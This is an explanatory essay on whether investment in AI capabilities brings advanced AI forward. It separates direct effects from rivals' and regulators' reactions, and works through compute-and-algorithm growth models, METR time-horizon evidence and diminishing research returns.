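# Does investing in AI capabilities bring advanced AI forward? Direct effects and the reactions to them

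## What the claim says and what would count against it

Capabilities investment is the money, computing power and skilled people that companies, governments and other funders devote to making artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable. It goes into chips, data centres, training runs and researchers' salaries. People usually expect more of it to make advanced AI arrive sooner.

But investment also changes what other people do. Rivals may respond to a successful product by increasing their own budgets. Researchers may use up the easy discoveries early and then make slower progress. Governments may become alarmed and regulate. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, disagree about whether these reactions are large enough to overturn the usual expectation that investment brings advanced AI sooner.

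### Dates, baselines and time gained

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A common milestone is the point at which AI can do all AI research and development without human help. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of this happening by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from the author's earlier estimate of around 15%.

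That revision is a change of belief, made after the author saw what recent models could do. A forecast can shorten in this way even if nobody's spending has moved the date. The effect of investment is instead the time gained, which is how much earlier the milestone arrives than in the baseline, the course events would have taken without that investment. If it arrives later than in the baseline, the time gained is negative.

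Nobody can observe the baseline, so every estimate of time gained depends on a judgement about what others would have done. If a laboratory publishes a training method in March that another team would have published in September, the method arrives six months early, but the milestone probably moves by far less because the method is one input among many. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, offered a working rule that assumes capabilities grow exponentially. Under this rule, if the rest of the field would have needed an estimated two weeks to make the same amount of progress, the work brought the milestone forward by two weeks.

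The first-order effect is how much the extra inputs themselves change the date, assuming everyone else behaves as they would have anyway. Second-order effects are the further changes that happen because investors, rivals, governments or later researchers react. In the example, the other team's plan to publish in September is part of the baseline. If that team reads the March paper, drops its own version and starts on the next problem, its change of plan is a second-order effect.

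### Two meanings of "dominate"

The total time gained is D + R, where D is the first-order time gained and R is the sum of all the second-order effects, measured in the same units and for the same milestone. D is positive as long as the extra inputs contribute something toward reaching the milestone.

The claim that first-order effects dominate can then mean either of two things. It may mean that the total keeps the direction of D, so that investment does bring the milestone forward once all the reactions are in. This requires R > −D. Or it may mean that D is the larger part, so that someone who ignored the reactions would still get the size roughly right. This requires |R| < D. With D at four weeks, three values of R pull the two readings apart:

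| Reactions (R) | Total (D + R) | Is the direction of D kept? | Is D the larger part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 week | 3 weeks earlier | Yes | Yes |
| +8 weeks | 12 weeks earlier | Yes | No |
| −5 weeks | 1 week later | No | No |

When R is +8, investment does speed up AI, but an estimate of four weeks is too low by a factor of three. So evidence that a product set off a spending race can support the claim about direction and, if the race is big enough, refute the claim about size. If R is smaller in size than D, it must be greater than −D, so investment still speeds up AI. The claim about size is therefore the stronger of the two and the easier to refute, and the table has no row in which it holds and the claim about direction fails.

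To refute the claim about direction, a critic has to show that the reactions together delay advanced AI by more than D. A slowdown after the investment doesn't show this, and neither does a single reaction larger than D, because R is the sum of all the reactions. For example, a rival's extra spending might bring advanced AI forward by six weeks and a later shortage of easy discoveries might delay it by six. R would then be zero, even though each reaction is larger than the four-week direct effect.

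When R is uncertain, investment can bring the milestone forward in most cases but delay it on average. Suppose the direct effect is 4 weeks, and there is a 90% chance that R is −1 week and a 10% chance that it is −40 weeks because the investment provokes a government ban. The milestone then arrives three weeks early in nine cases out of ten, but the average R is −4.9 weeks and the average total is −0.9 weeks. Anyone who says that investment brings AI forward should therefore say whether they mean usually or on average.

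The answer can also differ between milestones. In the discussion of Conjecture's post, another commenter imagined a button that instantly does half of all the remaining research. The field then does nothing for half of the remaining time before resuming its old schedule. If advanced AI was ten years off, a weaker system due in year three arrives immediately, three years early, but advanced AI still arrives in year ten. For advanced AI, D is five years, R is minus five, and the total is zero. The example is deliberately artificial, but it shows that we can't conclude that advanced AI will come sooner just because AI got better sooner. We also need to know what happens in between.

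### One project or the whole field

The dispute took its present shape in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and began with a single line of research. ChatGPT was built partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers had done much of the early work on RLHF, and some of their colleagues accused them of making AI more profitable and so hastening what they feared. Paul Christiano (2023), who had helped to lead the work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His "wild guess" was that everything he did there on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. In the comments, he and Oliver Habryka, a critic, went on to argue about ChatGPT's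 release, and ended with estimates of 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks.

These are estimates of the marginal effect of one researcher, paper or product while the rest of the field carries on. Christiano thinks we should by default expect safety research to have a small effect, because safety researchers are a small share of the field, they are not trying to speed things up, and research has diminishing returns when many people work on it at once. He adds that the details of a particular case can overturn this expectation.

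Conjecture objected that if every safety researcher reasoned in this way, their small accelerations would soon add up. This is a real difficulty, because marginal effects need not sum to the effect of the whole. If two teams are each a week from the same discovery, removing one would barely delay it, so each team's marginal effect is close to zero. Yet removing both may delay it by years. The more likely it is that others would soon have done the same work, the more a sum of marginal estimates will understate the group's combined effect.

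The opposite mistake, crediting the same change in full to several causes, is just as easy to make. Habryka had suggested that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that many other events could be credited with the same money (the founding of OpenAI, Google's decisions, the success of the transformer design on which language models rest), and that all the explanations together have to account for exactly 100% of the variation in investment. He then qualified this rule, because variances add up rather than effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events can each be responsible for a swing of $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². The swings go in both directions and partly cancel. He also thought that a large correction was needed for replaceability, and that it was better to ask how many dollars an event had moved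 forward in time, and how far.

Whether an effect belongs in D or R also depends on whether the investment is one project's or the whole field's. If the investment is OpenAI's spending on ChatGPT, Google's response is a reaction and belongs in R. If it is the entire industry's spending, Google's spending is part of the investment and its effect belongs in D. R then covers only the behaviour of those outside the industry, such as legislators, voters and lenders, and the effect of today's discoveries on later researchers' work. Replaceability also mostly stops mattering, because hardly anyone is left to do the work instead. A finding that reactions outweigh the direct effect for one product therefore does not carry over to the whole field, and a finding about the field may be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to publish a paper.

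### When, how fast, and whether earlier is worse

People arguing about acceleration often conflate when a milestone is reached, how fast progress is around that date, and whether reaching it early is bad.

Forecasters discuss the pace in terms of "takeoff". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* contrasts a world in which past AI progress does nothing to speed up future progress with one in which early coding tools help researchers a little and later systems do nearly all of the research. Pace and date can vary separately. Two worlds could both automate AI research in the same month of 2032, one after years of steady improvement and the other after a long flat stretch and a sudden climb. Investment today could therefore make the climb gentler without changing the date. Christiano made claims about both pace and date when he wrote that avoiding RLHF would mean slower progress now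 and "faster and more abrupt change later", but only the word "faster" bears on D + R.

Whether an earlier arrival is worse depends on what the lost time would have been used for. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic case for more time, which is that safety research takes time and developers need enough of it at each stage to make the next stage safe. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model to show how much a small shift may matter. Suppose that making artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do anything people can) safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years. The other 100 form four strands that take 25 calendar years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, the strands finish with a year to spare. If it comes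 two years sooner, they finish a year too late, even if the work that brought it forward also completed all of the other 900 person-years. Christiano thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no great harm and might even have been good. Two people could disagree in this way about whether an earlier arrival is worse and still agree exactly on D and R.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, similarly separates the probability of each arrival date from the good that a given effort would do if that date is right.

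"Dominate" can also mean "matter more than", a use that belongs with this question of value. One reader of Soares's note replied that research's effect on timelines often matters less than its other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build AI. That may be so, but the reply compares D + R as a whole with effects that are not measured in time, so it doesn't show whether D or R is larger.

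### Where the burden of proof lies

Because the baseline can't be observed, conclusions depend heavily on what one assumes before seeing any evidence. Conjecture put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to advance capabilities. It argued that the case for going ahead should be overwhelming, because money and prestige make people readier to find arguments for such work than against it, and because any one group can go ahead without the others' consent. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disagreed, and thought the pressures on safety researchers ran mostly the other way, since they were uneasy about contributing to a catastrophe and their peers respected safety work more. Conjecture's point is a fair reason to be suspicious of convenient arguments, but its rule is about how to act when unsure and does not make any particular value of R more likely.

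*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post written in August 2023, argues that claims that a second-order effect outweighs a first-order one are sometimes true, but that "your prior should be against" them (you should start out doubting them) until you have examined the details. The post applies this to an argument made by some opponents of a pause in AI development. They argue that a pause would build up an overhang, an unused stock of hardware, ideas or willingness to spend that developers could later turn quickly into progress, and that the rebound afterwards would do more harm than the pause had done good.

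The post's reason is that a pause would cut demand for chips, research and recruits together, so less would accumulate to drive a rebound than its opponents suppose. A more general reason is that D is positive if the extra inputs have any useful effect, while R reverses it only if other people notice and respond in the opposite direction, by more than the original push. Many opposing reactions also weaken as they take effect. If a field slows down because it is ahead of schedule and has used up the easy discoveries, the cause of the slowdown disappears once the lead is gone, and the total settles above zero. The exceptions are reactions that outlast the lead, such as a law that stays in force after the scare that produced it.

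This reasoning supports the claim about direction much better than the claim about size. It gives grounds for expecting R to stay above −D but almost none for expecting R to stay below +D, because a rival that doubles its budget in alarm has no reason to limit the increase to the value of the product that alarmed it.

The prior against a reversal is stronger for the date AI arrives than for the post's topic, which is whether a pause does net harm. The harm there is lost time for safety work with increasingly powerful models, and a rebound could cause it without bringing the final date forward. For a pause to bring that date forward, the field would have to overtake the position it would have held without a pause, not just catch up to it.

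The claim is still a presumption, and a reaction measured in a particular case outweighs it. Commenters on the post objected that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave chips and algorithms improving almost as before. If they are right, most of the expected delay from such a pause could disappear, whatever one believed at the start.

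## How extra money and researchers bring AI milestones forward

To estimate D, the direct time gained, we have to trace how extra money affects the finished model. A laboratory can spend it on training compute (the computing power for a model's final training), experimental compute (the computing power for research trials) or researchers, who use the trials to find better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a laboratory can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice as many. Capability therefore depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, which researchers call effective compute.

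Final training takes a fairly small share of research compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put final training's share at a tenth, based on an analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Turning money into compute also takes time. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long it takes at different scales. A laboratory that needs less than about $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the buyer needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. A small research group can therefore turn a grant into experiments within weeks,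 while a leading laboratory that raises $20 billion today is mostly buying compute that will be available in two or three years.

Epoch AI concluded that compute growth would soon slow, because investors want to see the returns from one round of investment before they fund the next, and each round takes longer than the last. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI pushed that date back to about 2035 to account for lead times.

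### A model of compute, algorithms and capability

Whitfill and his co-authors asked how much AI progress would slow if compute growth slowed. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that METR expects an AI system to complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete a two-hour task half the time. The system itself usually finishes much faster than the human. In early 2025 the best systems had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

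The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The 50% time horizon, in minutes |
| C | Training compute, in arithmetic operations |
| E | Experimental compute, in the same units |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, as a number that multiplies training compute |
| F | The rule that turns effective compute (A times C) into a time horizon |
| t | Time, in years |
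| λ | How strongly algorithmic research responds to more experimental compute |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve |

The second equation gives dA/dt, the speed at which efficiency rises, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The equation comes from growth economics, where it describes how research produces ideas. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of improvement; if λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by only about 41%. If β is 1, a constant research effort adds the same amount to A every year. Going from 1 to 2 doubles efficiency, but going from 2 to 3 raises it by only 50%, so percentage growth slows. In the model, β must be above zero, so percentage growth always slows unless experimental compute keeps growing.

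Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows exponentially, the numerator grows at a constant percentage rate. If the denominator grows more slowly than that, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes the denominator grow faster. If the denominator grows faster than the numerator, progress slows. Either way, the two growth rates converge, and A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap between the two rates closes within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

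Effective compute grows at the growth rate of C plus the growth rate of A. If laboratories keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, C and E grow at the same rate as total research compute, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate.

The remaining step is to relate the horizon to effective compute. The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, this can only happen if the elasticity was constant too, which makes F a power law (the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a fixed power). The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's does too.

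The paper estimates the elasticity at about 0.454 and takes a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these figures, using ten times the training compute and the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Using ten times as much of both kinds of compute makes it about 7.7 times as long, once the algorithms have caught up. So nearly half of the effect of extra compute, measured in doublings of the horizon, comes through better algorithms.

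### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether F is a power law. They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. If F is a power law, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

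The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little text for its size to make the best use of its compute. Replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model adjusted for this and raised R² to 0.949.

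This evidence is still limited, with 30 data points from two families, and the authors do not call it decisive. It also bears on only one of the two equations. Because the algorithms are the same throughout a family, the comparison cannot show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms at the required rate. The model's implied rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, gives some support for that second equation because it closely matches an earlier estimate made by other means. But the 95% confidence interval is so wide, from about twofold to 37-fold, that a match was likely anyway.

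The main model also leaves out researchers, on the assumption that compute, rather than people, limits research. An appendix adds them back by setting research input to E^(1−α) · L^α, where E is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers and α is their share of the work, about 0.67 at OpenAI. A 1% rise in researchers then improves algorithms about twice as much as a 1% rise in experimental compute. Even so, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

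This is because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold, hiring at that pace would account for about an eighth of the growth in the horizon. If a shortage of money also halved the growth of hiring, growth in the horizon would again fall by the full 50%.

### A one-off rise compared with faster growth

How much time extra investment saves depends on whether it raises the level of compute once or makes compute grow faster from then on. Suppose the whole field's compute is growing fivefold a year, and new funders permanently lift it to 10% above its old path. The field then reaches every later level of compute about 22 days sooner, because ordinary growth would have taken that long to supply the extra 10% (ln 1.1 / ln 5 = 0.059 years). At first, only the extra training compute has an effect, bringing AI milestones forward by about 11 days. The other 11 days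 are gained as the extra experiments improve the algorithms.

The gain is 22 days whether the milestone is two years off or ten. But if the funders instead make compute grow 5.5-fold a year, it is 10% above the old path after one year, 21% after two and 61% after five. The gain is then about 5.6% of however long the milestone would have taken (leaving out the time algorithms need to adjust):

| Milestone's distance in the baseline | Gain from a permanent 10% rise in compute | Gain from growth of 5.5-fold a year instead of fivefold |
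|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 days | 20 days |
| 2 years | 22 days | 41 days |
| 5 years | 22 days | 102 days |
| 10 years | 22 days | 204 days |

The training compute of leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year. When baseline growth is slower, a 10% increase gains more time, because ordinary growth would have taken longer to produce it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. At that pace, a 10% increase gains 44 days.

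When only one laboratory adds compute, the field gains much less time. If a laboratory owns a fifth of the field's compute and adds 10% to its own, the field has 2% more, which brings milestones forward by about 4.5 days even if every laboratory learns of the others' discoveries immediately. In the version of the model that includes researchers, if compute grows fivefold a year and the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold, 10% more compute gains about 19 days and 10% more researchers gains about 9. Which is the better purchase depends on what each costs.

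None of these figures depends on the exact form of F. A milestone arrives when effective compute crosses some threshold, and the investment changes the crossing date wherever the threshold lies. An error in measuring time horizons can therefore put a milestone in the wrong year without changing the 22 days. Such an error does change the gain from faster growth, because that gain depends on how far off the milestone is.

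### What slower compute growth would cost

Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast time horizons under OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under the plans, compute would grow at about its historical pace until around 2028, then more slowly.

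If compute stayed on its old trend, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's plans, it would reach them in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. AI is less reliable on longer tasks, so at any date the tasks it can complete at 80% reliability are shorter than those it can complete at 50%. It therefore has more progress left to make at 80% reliability when compute growth slows, and more of that progress happens at the slower pace.

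The delays could be longer. A downward-bending curve (R² = 0.972) fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a straight line. On this curve, each further gain in the horizon takes more compute than the last. If the forecast uses it, the delay to one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

The forecast delays also give an estimate of D for the spending that would prevent them by keeping compute on its old path after 2028. That spending would bring one-month tasks forward by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. These figures are much larger than 22 days because they come from a change in growth that lasts for years. The forecast also uses OpenAI to represent the leading edge of the field, so the field's delay would be shorter if OpenAI slowed down and its rivals did not.

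### What has changed since the forecast

Time horizons soon grew faster than the trend in the forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's 2026 revision of its tests, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours with ten months of the year left, as Cotra (2026) discussed in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

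A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. Doubling every seven months from February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, would reach that length in spring 2028, and doubling every four months would reach it in mid-2027. Both dates fall before or near the start of the expected slowdown in OpenAI's compute, so most of the four-year delay to one-month tasks at 50% reliability disappears. The slowdown would instead delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

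The starting point is very uncertain, however. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the true value is 5.3 hours, growth at the old pace would not reach a working month until about the start of 2029. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

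The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a shift of that size moves a milestone by about five months.

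Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. On METR's suite, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the fast growth before 2025, but not the growth since, because by then the best systems had already passed 30 minutes.

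In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November with tests that included far longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when the researchers asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

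Data from inside the laboratories also suggest that benchmark horizons considerably overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's figures and about 9 minutes from Google's, compared with the more than six hours that others extrapolated from capability scores. If he is right, the automation of AI research is further away than METR's chart suggests, and a lasting increase in compute growth would bring it forward by more.

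### Progress that compute growth does not explain

The faster horizon growth is hard to reconcile with the model. Going from threefold to tenfold a year means growing about 2.1 times as fast on a log scale. If the horizon's growth rate is strictly proportional to compute's, compute that had been growing fivefold a year would have had to grow about 29-fold, and nothing suggests that it did.

*METR Time Horizons* notes that laboratories have been giving a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. Such a shift breaks the assumption that compute stays divided in the same proportions, but it can't continue forever.

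AI systems may also be speeding up the research. In the model, algorithmic progress is assumed to depend on experimental compute alone, so extra labour, human or artificial, makes no difference. The paper states that its forecast holds only until AI can accelerate its own development through software. METR researchers wrote in a later note that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

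The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

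How the new source of progress affects D depends on whether it would exist without the extra money. If effective compute is now growing twice as fast for reasons unrelated to investment, a permanent 10% rise in compute gains 11 days instead of 22, because the field would soon have reached the same point anyway. But some of the new progress comes from paying for coding agents, and the model has no term for this spending. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of coding agents a day in October 2026. In a survey, the median answer was that keeping the best agents for three months was worth giving up 30% of a team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

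### OpenAI's larger compute plans

The spending plans in the forecast are also out of date. The Information's headline in September 2025 put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a target of $600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) put the new total at $750 billion by 2030. These totals may not all cover the same years or costs, and they presumably include the compute OpenAI needs to serve its customers, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out.

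A larger total doesn't necessarily prevent the slowdown in the forecast. Going from $600 billion to $856 billion is a 43% increase. If that raised research compute by 43% in every year without changing its growth rate, milestones would arrive about 81 days earlier with compute growing fivefold a year, or a little over five months earlier with 2.2-fold growth. To recover years of delay, OpenAI would have to keep its compute growing faster after 2028.

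OpenAI's latest reported finances point to slower growth before then. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, says the company expects its spending to exceed its revenue by $45 billion in 2026 and by $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. That implies total spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, a rise of about 1.8-fold. This is smaller than the 2.2-fold growth in compute spending that Epoch AI reported for 2024 to 2025, though the planned total is much larger. Compute may well grow faster than total spending, because the total includes salaries and other costs, and chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

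## Why each further dollar buys less time

If the field's compute is growing fivefold a year, permanently doubling it brings AI milestones forward by about 157 days. Adding the same amount again gains only 92 days, and a third addition gains 65. Each addition gains less time because it raises the total by a smaller percentage than the one before.

Even these figures assume that extra money turns fully into useful research. It often doesn't, because ideas get harder to find, people working at the same time duplicate each other's work, researchers and compute are of limited use without each other, and chips and experts are scarce.

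### Harder ideas

In most fields that economists have measured, each improvement takes more research than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the model of compute and algorithms, β stands for this effect.

β can be small even when the total cost has risen a great deal. Chip density doubles about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law, so it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold rise in researchers over 21 doublings is about 15% per doubling, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) has the same figure for Moore's Law, calculated with a wage series that rises slightly faster than the main paper's. On that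 basis β is 1.6 for American agriculture and 2.5 for the American economy as a whole. With a β of 2.5, the economy needs nearly six times as many researchers after each doubling of productivity to keep growing at the same rate. One of the two series for cotton goes the other way, with research becoming more productive over time.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the ratio λ/β for several kinds of software. The lower this ratio, the more research effort has to grow, each time efficiency doubles, to keep progress steady:

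| Field | λ/β | Growth in research effort needed per doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | About 9 times |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.08 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.5 times |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.2 times |

The figure for the US economy comes from Bloom and colleagues. The Stockfish estimate is the most reliable of the software estimates because it uses 255 measurements of the program's progress and daily counts of the tests run on it. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing would have given a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the actual estimate. For each of the other four fields, Erdil and his co-authors had only one figure for long-run progress and a count of published authors. Their 90% range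 for linear programming is about 0.25 to 3.1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio for AI as a whole at roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both about tripled each year. It cites estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training. With inputs tripling, that range would put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.1. Inputs may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

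All of these ratios assume that research causes the progress. Erdil and colleagues found surprisingly little support for this in Bloom's data on the US economy. The number of researchers and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of figures help separate β from λ only about as much as three independent observations would. The data can't rule out that extra researchers had no effect.

The chess data do show an effect (p = 0.004), but its cause is uncertain because people may do more research when a project looks promising. Likewise, investors put money into AI partly because they see fast progress, so spending and progress would rise together even if the spending did little. The case that investment speeds up AI therefore relies on both these correlations and knowledge of how laboratories use compute and staff.

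As the field grows, each further dollar buys less time because it pays for a smaller percentage increase in research. The field has to keep growing to maintain its pace as ideas get harder to find. Harder ideas alone don't reduce the days gained from a given percentage increase, because a high β slows the field both with and without the extra money. In the model, a permanent 10% rise in compute eventually gains 22 days whatever the value of β. Suppose the field spends $10 billion this year, and its spending and compute grow 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's compute spending did between 2024 and 2025. An extra $1 billion raises this year's total by 10%. Two years later the total is $48 billion, and an extra $1 billion raises it by only 2%. At that growth rate, the time gained falls from 44 days to about nine.

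### Duplicated work

Two laboratories that keep their methods secret may run the same experiments. Even if everyone shares everything, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Both problems make λ less than 1, so doubling the research effort less than doubles the speed of progress. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves's review of earlier studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate that λ is 0.39, which means that twice as many tests make the program improve about 31% faster.

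The estimates of λ for the other kinds of software are imprecise, with ranges that start at about 0.2 and end between 6 and 11. When research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β but provide little information about λ or β separately.

The loss of time is easiest to see in a field that isn't growing. Suppose that 100 researchers would need ten years to reach some level of algorithmic efficiency, and that they have as much compute as they can use. The table gives the wait for larger teams, with the total work in brackets:

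| Researchers | Wait if λ = 1 | Wait if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years (1,000 person-years) | 10 years (1,000 person-years) |
| 200 | 5 years (1,000) | 7.1 years (1,414) |
| 400 | 2.5 years (1,000) | 5 years (2,000) |
| 800 | 1.25 years (1,000) | 3.5 years (2,828) |

With λ at 0.5, doubling the team from 100 to 200 saves 2.9 years instead of five. Going from 400 to 800 saves only 1.5 years, and at 800 nearly two-thirds of the work is effectively wasted.

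Duplication reduces the time gained by much less when the whole field is growing quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year and stays permanently 10% above its old path, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 delays the improvement in algorithms, but the eventual gain is still 22 days, provided that λ/β stays the same. Half of the improvement arrives in about ten months instead of five, and the gain for a milestone one year away is about 17 days instead of just under 20. In such a field, duplication mainly weakens the effect of investment made shortly before a milestone.

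### Researchers without enough compute

AI research needs both compute and people who know which experiments to run, but up to a point one can replace the other. A larger team might design its experiments more carefully, or learn from smaller experiments, and so need less compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two inputs replace each other easily and are called substitutes. When σ is below 1, they are called complements, and a shortage of one increasingly limits what the other can do. When σ is zero, the firm needs them in fixed proportions.

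Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations in all from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58 when the model's inputs were researchers and compute. The estimate was −0.10 when the inputs were researchers and near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in scale to the training of the firm's largest models. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

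The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. The firms spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as its price fell, which people usually do when they can replace something expensive with something cheap. But if near-frontier experiments are the real input, the firms spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't manage without it.

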